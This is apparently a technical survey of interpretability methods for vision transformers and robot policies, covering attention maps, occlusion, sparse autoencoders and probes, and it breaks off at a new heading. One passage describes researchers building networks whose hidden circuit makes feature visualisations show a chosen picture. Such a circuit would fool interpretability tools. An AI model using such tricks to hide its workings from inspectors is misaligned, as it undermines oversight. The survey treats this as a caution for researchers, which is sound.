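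*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Grad-CAM, for instance, assumes that the network ends in a spatial grid of features, but in some families it does not. The paper also tested Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the summed scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, and could not distinguish its results from noise. *HiLRP* promotes its own method, so its findings about the other methods need independent confirmation.

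### Bright patches on blank walls

Attention maps from vision transformers often have a few very bright patches in empty parts of the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traced them to patches whose activation vectors are unusually long. In the largest DINOv2 model, these vectors have a norm above 150, according to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), which summarises the findings. They tend to appear where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, as on a plain wall. Probes recover less about a patch's own pixels from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but more about the whole image. The network probably overwrites patches it can spare and uses them to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright patch on the wall behind a robot means that other positions are using the information stored there, not that the wall affected the decision.

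Engineers can give the network somewhere else to store this information by adding a few empty positions, called registers, to the input sequence and training the network with them. This made maps from DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the long vectors and editing their activations.

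The full distribution of norms is a better check for the problem than a percentile cutoff. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the top 2 per cent of norms for each model, which flags about five patches out of 256 even in a network with no stray patches.

### Attention maps on robot policies

Two studies of OpenVLA measured attention differently and reached results that seem to contradict each other. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) looked in the middle layers for attention to the object that the instruction names. It describes the model's attention as diffuse and often drawn to the background, unlike that of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the action positions, and counted attention to the robot's arm as well as to task objects. The patch that received the most attention lay on the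 robot or a task object 96 per cent of the time for OpenVLA, against 63 per cent for π0.5.

The heat map can also change with the choice of layer, head and moment. *AimBot* (2025) bases its OpenVLA-OFT maps on the eleventh head of the first layer. In π0, *StairVLA* (2026) found that first-layer attention to the image grows over the denoising steps. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the actions in a chunk attend to the same image and text positions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, so the map can't explain why the fifth action differs from the first.

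A map from the action positions also misses visual information that reaches them indirectly. OpenVLA's image patches come before the instruction, so the instruction positions can collect visual information and pass it to the action positions. When Shi and colleagues blocked the action positions from attending to the image, the model still succeeded 44 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, down from 75.5 per cent. On the long tasks, however, the same block cut success from 58 to 1 per cent.

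π0.5 provides the clearest warning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved the requested object and found that attention from the words naming it followed it to its new place, at 6.4 times the image average. Yet the gripper closed on the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes and usually went to the object's place in training. When the researchers stopped the action positions from reading the instruction directly, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 on a stricter count, while the action positions' attention to the object hardly changed.

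### Occlusion on robot policies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use random occlusion instead. Their method draws $N$ random masks, blurs the hidden patches and measures how far the predicted action moves. A patch's score is the average disturbance over the masks that hid it:

$$S=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2\,(1-m_k)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action for the intact image, $\hat a_k$ is the action under mask $k$, $m_k$ is 1 for visible patches and 0 for hidden ones, and $p$ is the probability that a patch stays visible. The paper uses 100 masks and $p=0.3$, but it describes $p$ as the share hidden when reporting its experiments, so anyone repeating them should check the code. One map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, compared with 0.08 seconds for a single action. On π0.5, every mask must use the same starting noise.

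The team altered irrelevant parts of the scene and compared the change in the map with the change in the action. The correlation between the two changes was 0.64 to 0.78 for random occlusion maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. Task success was lower when a larger share of the top-scoring patches fell on irrelevant background, with a correlation of −0.77. That was the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs the team tried. The tasks included both trained and entirely new ones, so part of this correlation may reflect how familiar the task was.

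These scores still measure effects on the next action, not on the outcome of the task. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) replaced whole inputs of OpenVLA-OFT, such as the wrist camera, during one phase of a rollout and ran the task to its end. Removing inputs in the order the method ranked them reduced success faster than removing them in order of their immediate effect on the action (0.81 against 0.67, with 0.28 for a random order). The most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks, so a map of a single frame wouldn't represent the whole episode. The method is coarse, since it scores whole inputs over whole phases, and it needs 2,688 simulated evaluations per task with five phases and four inputs.

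### Causal confusion: the brake light

A heat map can accurately show which pixels a policy relies on even when the policy is wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes policies that mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. In the standard example, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells, a dashboard lamp comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Drivers brake over many frames in a row, so the rule "brake when the lamp is on" matches the recordings except at the start and end of each stop, and training rewards it. On the road, the lamp stays off until the car brakes, so a car following this rule never starts to brake. The 2019 paper found that more information can make an imitator worse, because a policy that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn from the road.

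A good heat map would mark the lamp, and an engineer would probably notice. The fault is harder to spot when the consequence appears where the engineer expects to see activity, such as on a robot's gripper. In a demonstration, a half-closed gripper predicts further closing, because the operator began to close it a moment earlier. A policy that has learned only to continue the movement would produce a bright spot on the gripper, and so would a policy that compares the gripper's position with the bowl's. *Embodied Interpretability* counts the arm and gripper as relevant regions, so both policies would pass its background measure. De Haan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with targeted interventions, in which they either let the policy act in the environment or ask the expert what to do in selected situations.

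### Checks before trusting a map

1. Record the output, layer, position, denoising step and noise seed behind the map. Change the seed and compute it again. If the bright area moves, the map describes the noise as much as the scene.
2. Randomise the weights from the output layer down and compare the signed values by rank correlation, not by eye. Run an edge detector on the same image for comparison.
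3. Hide the top-scoring patches, then hide the same number at random. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) subtracts the average effect of random masks, because masking disturbs a policy wherever it falls. Repeat with a different replacement, such as blur instead of the mean colour.
4. On a transformer, plot the norms of the patch activations and cover the pixels under any outlier. If the output barely moves, the patch is probably storage, and activation patching is the better tool for finding out what it holds.
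5. Write the explanation in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend: this object is salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. Then move the object and see whether the map and the behaviour both change as the explanation predicts.
6. Separate causes from consequences. Light the brake lamp on an empty road, or start the arm with its gripper half closed and no bowl beneath it.
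7. Mask the region throughout complete rollouts, and compare the success rate with that of rollouts in which a region of equal size is masked elsewhere.

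## Finding features inside a vision network

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a network's output, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the patches over a bowl are bright, the network may be using the bowl's colour, the curve of its rim or the shadow beneath it, and each cue would fail under different conditions. Researchers therefore study units inside the network to find out which property of the image each one responds to. They started with single neurons, but many neurons respond to several things, so most recent work trains a sparse autoencoder, which learns a new set of units from the network's activations.

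### Describing a single neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples can be ambiguous. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on lawns, the neuron could be detecting fur or grass.

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels, step by step, in the direction that raises the neuron's activation $a(x)$:

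$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and the network's weights stay fixed. The derivative is the same as in a gradient map, but with the neuron's activation in place of the output score. This procedure alone tends to produce fine-grained noise, so practitioners also shift the image slightly between steps or penalise sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. If the finished image shows fur and no grass, the neuron probably detects fur.

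Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the viewer's judgement with a count. It uses images in which people have outlined and named the objects, parts and textures. For neuron $k$, the method marks the locations $M_k(x)$ where the activation is unusually high and compares them with the outlines $L_c(x)$ of concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

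If a neuron is highly active at 40 locations, wheels cover 60, and 20 locations belong to both groups, the score is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. The method can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) add in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that it works poorly when a concept is spread over several neurons or when one neuron encodes several concepts.

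### Curves, cars and written labels

The most detailed work on single neurons is on InceptionV1, whose curve detectors each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* reports such neurons in every vision model its team had explored in detail. It argues that if every neuron were this meaningful, researchers could eventually reverse engineer a whole network.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied how neurons combine by looking for circuits, which are sets of neurons together with the weights that connect them. One example is a neuron that detects cars. It takes input from neurons in the layer below that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each weight in a convolutional filter applies to one position, so the weights can encode a layout. The weights from the window detector are positive at the top of the filter and negative at the bottom,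 and those from the wheel detector are the reverse. An engineer can infer from this that the neuron responds to windows above wheels, and can test the inference with a picture of an overturned car.

Single neurons in CLIP can represent much more abstract concepts. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Other neurons respond to art styles, geographical regions or facial expressions. The team found most neurons in one version of CLIP easy to interpret using only feature visualisation and dataset examples.

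The Spider-Man neuron helps explain why CLIP can mistake a written word for the object it names. When OpenAI's researchers attached a handwritten note reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. If a neuron responds equally to an object and to its written name, later layers can't use that neuron to tell which of the two is in the image. A robot whose encoder has such neurons could mistake a labelled box for the product named on it.

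Researchers have found other faults by looking at combinations of neurons. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of visualisations made from hundreds of thousands of activations. An atlas for frying pans and woks suggested that the classifier treated noodles as evidence for a wok. The team then fooled the classifier 45 per cent of the time by adding noodles to the corner of an image. Other human-designed attacks exploited detectors that the network uses for more than one purpose, and some worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

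### When the synthetic picture misleads

The noodle experiment mattered because a feature visualisation can be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks with an extra circuit that distinguishes synthetic visualisations from photographs. The neuron under study behaves normally on photographs, but during the optimisation the extra circuit controls its response, and the procedure produces an arbitrary picture that the researchers chose in advance.

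Engineers are unlikely to find deliberate manipulation in an ordinary model, but Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks and found that they process visualisations very differently from photographs. A visualisation may therefore produce high activation through processing that photographs never trigger. Stevens and colleagues cite this work in arguing more broadly that feature visualisation offers no way to check whether the pattern it shows drives the model's behaviour. The method is still useful for suggesting an explanation, which an engineer can then test on photographs with and without the supposed property.

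### The cat-and-car neuron

One InceptionV1 neuron became the standard example of a unit without a clear meaning. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Such polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle to studying circuits, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). An engineer who finds a strong weight from this neuron to a later one doesn't know whether the later neuron is using information about cats or cars.

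The usual explanation was superposition. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear in the same picture, so the network loses little by storing both in one neuron.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that explanation in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

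Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one root idea and grows related branches during training, which can end up far from the root. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay at length, including its claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. An observer who describes neurons only by listing objects would call all of these pose neurons polysemantic.

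The two readings predict different inputs to a neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into purer units by identifying the circuit below it that is relevant to each meaning. If cat faces and car fronts reached the neuron through separate circuits, that would favour the superposition reading, whereas if both reached it mostly through the same detectors of slanted edges, that would favour Cammarata's. Another test would be to show the network a V drawn on a blank background, because superposition gives no reason to expect a strong response to it.

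The reported responses to pool tables and foxes make the V shape a good explanation of this one neuron. The evidence for the larger claim comes mostly from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. After re-examining that model, he now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

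With 500 neurons, chance would move that estimate by only about four percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning" could move it much further. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz warns against reading the figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, since the models and the standards both changed.

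Other critics doubt how much would follow even if the description of single neurons were right. Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. *Media Monitor* (2026) takes both remarks from MIT Technology Review. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that Cammarata himself presents the argument as a working hypothesis. A technical companion paper has yet to appear.

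If he is right, engineers can often interpret a network's neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. It would then be worth spending a few minutes checking whether the images that most activate a neuron share a shape or pose before training a second network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Engineers train it on stored activations and leave the vision network unchanged. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into $n$ feature values, where $n$ is much larger than $d$:

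$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or present to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction is therefore a fixed offset plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its value. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both offsets to minimise

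$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation and still reconstruct it perfectly.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with both offsets at zero. The SAE can rebuild the activation $(1.2,1.6)$ exactly from the first two features, with values 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with value 2. The feature values add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second. With $\lambda=0.1$, the losses are 0.28 and 0.20, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate how strongly that feature is present. If the third feature has value $f$, the loss is $(2-f)^2+0.1f$,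 which is smallest at $f=1.95$ rather than 2.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest feature values, setting the rest to zero. If the encoder in the example uses the same directions as the decoder, the three values are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $K=1$, the SAE keeps only the third, which rebuilds the activation exactly. The drawback is that a blank wall gets as many features as a crowded table. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations instead, so a complex image can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

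An engineer also must choose which activations to use. One option is a single vector per image, such as the class token, but the resulting features describe the whole image without showing where anything is. Stevens and colleagues instead train on randomly sampled patches, which gives every feature a map of where it is active. To compare whole images, one can take each feature's highest value over all the patches. Patch-level training suits a robot better when location matters, at least in the earlier layers.

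### What the dictionaries contain

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to the network that the circuits researchers had studied by hand. The SAEs found curve detectors that were missing from the known family, and they split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The new curve detectors are useful evidence because researchers already knew what a complete family should look like.

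Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responds to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another responds to accidents, including car crashes, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal. These images have little in common in colour or outline.

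The team then looked for the same concepts in DINOv2. The closest match to the Brazil feature fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. The closest match to the accident feature missed some of the examples. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with captions gives CLIP cultural and abstract knowledge that training on images alone doesn't provide.

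That conclusion is plausible, because captions often name countries and events. But not finding a feature is weaker evidence than finding one, because an SAE may fail to give a concept its own feature even when the activations contain it. The team also chose the concepts by looking at CLIP first. Training a probe for "Brazil" on each encoder would be a fairer comparison. The lamp result also shows why an engineer should check a feature in both directions. A feature can look like a Brazil detector on a few chosen pictures, while the images it responds to most show otherwise.

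### Changing a feature to test its name

Even a feature with consistent top images may have no influence on the output. An SAE makes this easy to test, because each feature corresponds to a known direction in the original activations. For every patch, Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, reconstruct it and store the error $e=x-\hat{x}$. They change the value of the chosen feature, decode again and add the error back:

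$$x'=W_{\text{dec}}\,f'(x)+b_{\text{dec}}+e$$

Here $f'(x)$ is the edited list of feature values. The rest of the model then runs on $x'$, and the team compares its output with the output on $x$.

Adding the error back keeps the parts of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Suppose the activation in the small example is $(1.3,1.6)$ instead. With $K=1$, the third feature has value 2.06 and the reconstruction is $(1.236,1.648)$, leaving an error of $(0.064,-0.048)$. Setting the feature to zero removes the reconstruction but keeps the error. If the engineer left the error out, any change in the output could come from removing either the feature or the error. Omitting the error can be disastrous in a robot policy, as Jin and colleagues found when their reconstructions failed at layer 16 of OpenVLA.

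In bird classification, changing features for particular markings altered the predicted species as expected. In segmentation, where the model assigns a class to each part of an image, researchers could suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The segmentation test is more informative because it also checks for side effects. An edit that removes sand could easily disrupt the labels for the sky or the people on the beach too, which would mean the feature represents more than sand. These models classify still images, so the results don't show that the same edit would change a robot's movement in the intended way.

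### Scoring explanations automatically

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one at a time. For language models, researchers use a model to generate an explanation of a feature, then test whether the explanation predicts the feature's activity. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test, called an autointerpretability score, to images.

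Their procedure begins with the ten images that activate a feature most. It divides each image into a four-by-four grid, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model receives the captions from five of the images and the feature's activity in each square, then proposes a common concept. The same model then uses that concept and the captions from ten new images to predict the feature's activity in each square. Five of the new images activate the feature strongly, and five are chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

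A score near 1 would mean that a reader could use the explanation to predict where the feature will be active. When the team shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the procedure depends on the content of the captions.

The team also compared the score with human judgement. Sixteen people tried to explain two features, "branches" and "water", and predict their activity. Across 14 survey images, the correlation between their scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The model did better than the average participant on both features. The result is encouraging, but a test on two fairly simple concepts can't show how well the method handles subtle ones.

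Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image encoders and three datasets. Every SAE reconstructed its activations well, capturing between 89 and 99 per cent of the variance, but the average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. One TopK SAE captured 95 per cent of the variance and had the lowest score, so a feature's name may be unreliable even when the SAE reconstructs activations well.

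Other common measures were no better as substitutes. The monosemanticity score, for instance, measures whether the images that strongly activate a feature resemble one another. It didn't correlate with the autointerpretability score, and neither correlated strongly with any other measure. According to the paper's abstract, the established measures don't correlate with one another either, but the results include three exceptions. Two of these were unexpected. For example, SAEs with fewer active features had dictionaries with more similar directions, although in theory an SAE should have both few active features and nearly perpendicular directions.

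These correlations pool only three types of SAE, so they may largely reflect differences between the types. The SAEs also varied widely in sparsity. The standard type had about half of its features active at once and the TopK type about a fifth, neither of which is very sparse. The third type, which selects features one by one and subtracts each from what remains to be explained, used less than 1 per cent of its features. It had the highest autointerpretability score in six of the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

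The measures also have limits. A caption for a 56-pixel square may leave out the property that activates a feature, so a low autointerpretability score can result from the caption rather than the feature. The monosemanticity scores were at most 0.11, far lower than the roughly 0.1 to 0.6 reported for SAEs trained on whole images. This could be because a clear local feature such as "branch" occurs in pictures that otherwise look nothing alike.

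### Testing features against human annotations

Researchers don't need captions if their images have labelled attributes. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained sparse autoencoders on one vector per image from CLIP and DINOv2, then searched for features that were active on images with a given attribute and inactive on the others.

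A single attribute often needs several features. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up across the dictionary, so one feature might respond to stripes and another to the belly region. Feature absorption occurs when a general feature has gaps that more specialised ones fill. An SAE may also merge concepts that usually appear together. Klotz and colleagues therefore allow up to three features per attribute. Their procedure picks the best match, sets aside the images it accounts for, and looks for the feature that best matches the remaining ones. It stops when another feature no longer improves the result. (The paper's printed formula for the match counts an attribute as present only if all the selected features are active, but its algorithm requires just one, so anyone implementing the score should follow the algorithm.)

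A good match may still be a coincidence. If spotted birds usually sit on branches, a branch feature will match "spotted breast". Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one attribute, such as the same bird in the same pose with a solid or a spotted breast. They then calculated

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the features matched to the added attribute, counting each feature as on or off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose in 100 pairs the "spotted" feature switches on 60 times and off 10 times, while the "solid" feature switches off 40 times and on 10 times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3 and the score is 0.8. A branch feature would stay the same in both pictures and score zero.

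The team checked its measures on an SAE with random weights and on random activity, much as Adebayo and colleagues had checked heat maps. The matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed. A measure of how well the SAE preserves the similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. An engineer who relied on either of the last two measures could mistake a useless SAE for a good one.

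Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better, even after the team subtracted the matches that an untrained SAE achieves by chance, but many responded less reliably to the edited pictures. This decline was sharpest for TopK SAEs trained on birds. They recommend moderate sizes, though the best size differed between datasets and SAE types. Choosing a size for a robot's camera images would require a separate test, preferably with edits such as moving a cup or changing its colour.

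### Features that change with the training run

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. In the small example, two different sets of features rebuilt the same activation perfectly. With thousands of features there are many more alternatives, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features unstable or fragile. In one of them, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared about 30 per cent of their features.

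A feature that appears in only one SAE training run may still predict or influence behaviour, but it's weak evidence that the network itself uses that particular unit. This matters if an engineer wants to cite the feature as evidence of how a robot works. The engineer can check by training a second SAE from a different random start, finding the direction in the new dictionary closest to the feature, and seeing whether the two respond to the same images.

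Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for large vision models in 2025 to reduce the differences between dictionaries learned in separate training runs. An ordinary SAE can learn any direction in activation space, whereas an archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the dictionary within the range of the data, so separate runs can differ less. A stable feature can still be hard to interpret, so the tests against annotations and edited images are still necessary.

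Some of the instability may come from looking for the wrong kind of structure. Goodfire argues that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes, while SAEs look only for straight lines. For example, the orientation of a curve changes continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it forms a loop. An SAE has to cover the loop with separate features, each for a narrow range of angles, and the data don't determine where one range ends and the next begins. The position of a robot's gripper could cause a similar problem, since it also varies continuously.

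An SAE may not be the best tool when the engineer already knows which property matters and has labels for it. Klotz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each attribute directly on the original activations, and these probes matched the annotations much better than any type of SAE did.

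## Probing what a robot policy represents

A probe needs labels, such as the position of the bowl in each frame. Simulators store the position of every object at every step, so they can label thousands of frames without human help. But high probe scores are easy to get, and they can be much weaker evidence of what the policy represents than they seem.

### Fitting a probe

Researchers run the policy, save each layer's activations at every step, and pair them with the simulator's labels for the same moment. For a yes-or-no property such as "the bowl is on the plate", a linear probe computes

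$$\hat y=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as distance, the probe leaves out $\sigma$ and predicts the number directly. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the policy's weights. Each layer gets its own probe, and the probes' scores on held-out data show where in the network the property is easiest to read.

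The held-out data should consist of whole episodes. A policy acts several times a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the test set is a random selection of frames, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and a probe can score well by memorising episodes. To claim that a probe works on new table layouts, researchers need to hold out entire layouts too.

A score also needs controls. A probe on the raw input measures how much of the answer was available before any processing by the policy. A probe on shuffled labels measures how well the procedure fits random labels. It is better to swap labels between whole episodes than to shuffle single frames, because robot labels change slowly and a control without that smoothness is too easy to beat. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, measures how much image information the architecture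 passes on without training. Training has made a property easier to read only if the probe on the trained network beats all of these controls.

### What 95 per cent accuracy can hide

Suppose the bowl is on the table in 950 of 1,000 test frames. A probe that always predicts "on the table" is 95 per cent accurate without using any information from the activations. A second probe that does use them correctly flags 25 of the 50 frames in which the bowl is off the table and wrongly flags 25 others, so it is also 95 per cent accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 0.50 for the first probe and 0.74 for the second. Macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, is 0.49 for the first and 0.74 for the second.

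In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenVLA in 50 successful episodes, five for each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Detector functions labelled every frame with 224 statements about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1", and 12 about the action, such as "the gripper holds bowl 1" or "the arm should move towards the plate". At each of 33 depths, they trained one probe for the object statements and one for the action statements, with the data split by episode. They reported plain accuracy, which was above 0.90 at most depths and clearly lower only at the first, before any layer of the language model had run.

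Lu and colleagues dropped every label that was true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames. A label true in 98 per cent of frames could still be included, and the paper doesn't report the score a probe would get by always giving the same answer, so 0.90 could be a good result for one label and a poor one for another. The team warn that their data had too little variety. Apart from the two bowls, every object stayed in the same place across all ten tasks, and the robot always carried a bowl to the plate. They had expected object statements to be readable in earlier layers than action statements, but found no such pattern and suspect that the data were too easy to reveal it. They also used only successful episodes, in which the arm heads for the plate once it has the bowl, so a probe for "should move towards the plate" could do well by detecting only a closed grip.

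### Predicting what happens next

Whether a bowl is on a plate is visible in the camera image, so finding it in the activations is no surprise. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked instead for information about the future. They averaged the model's embeddings of the image patches into one vector $e_t$ per step and trained probes to predict how it would change over the next $K$ steps:

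$$\Delta e_{t\to t+K}=e_{t+K}-e_t$$

Predicting the difference matters because consecutive scenes are so similar that a probe could predict $e_{t+1}$ almost perfectly by copying $e_t$. The probes read activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 during 400 LIBERO episodes. Their score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Depending on the suite, the best probes reached 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead, where noise in the embeddings outweighs the change in the scene, and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead.

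Probes on activations beat probes on embeddings in every suite and at every horizon, and all 123 shuffled-label tests favoured the real labels. The comparison with embeddings is somewhat biased towards activations, because the best activation score was chosen from a larger set of probes, some of which also received the embeddings. Linear probes scored higher than small neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, but only 13 of those differences were significant at the 95 per cent level.

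Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, meaning internal knowledge of how states follow one another, but the data allow a simpler explanation. A policy's activations must contain the movement it is about to make, and an arm about to move left will change the picture in a predictable way. A probe could therefore succeed by reading the chosen action, even if the network held no information about what any other action would do. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in language models, where readable information about a future event may reflect anticipation or may only be useful for the current prediction.

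Jeong and colleagues get around this by trying many actions from the same state. Their theory, in which the direction for reading a future quantity depends on the planned movement, leads to a probe with two parts:

$$\hat\psi = z^\top c + z^\top M\,S(\mathbf{u})$$

Here $z$ is a compressed activation from OpenVLA-OFT, $\mathbf{u}$ is a candidate action chunk, and training fits the vector $c$ and the matrix $M$. The first term estimates the quantity's current value, and the second estimates how much the chunk will change it. $S(\mathbf{u})$, the signature of the chunk, is a list of numbers that summarises the movement. Some entries add up each component of the action over time, while others capture the order of the movements. Order matters because a wheeled robot that turns and then drives ends up in a different place from one that drives and then turns, even though the totals are the same.

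The team used one LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, and ran 32 candidate chunks from each of 404 states. On held-out episodes, a fixed probe read the mugs' current heights with an $R^2$ of 0.96 and 0.97, but its $R^2$ for their heights after the movement was only 0.64 and 0.62. Adding the second term raised those to 0.95 and 0.96. The gain for horizontal positions was smaller. A version in which a given chunk has the same effect in every state predicted the changes in the mugs' positions less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for the original. This is expected because closing the gripper moves a mug only if the mug is between the fingers.

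This is better evidence than a probe on the policy's actions, though it covers one model and one task. Part of the physics may also be in the fitted matrix $M$ rather than in the policy. Fitting the same formula to the simulator's coordinates would show how much the activations contribute.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

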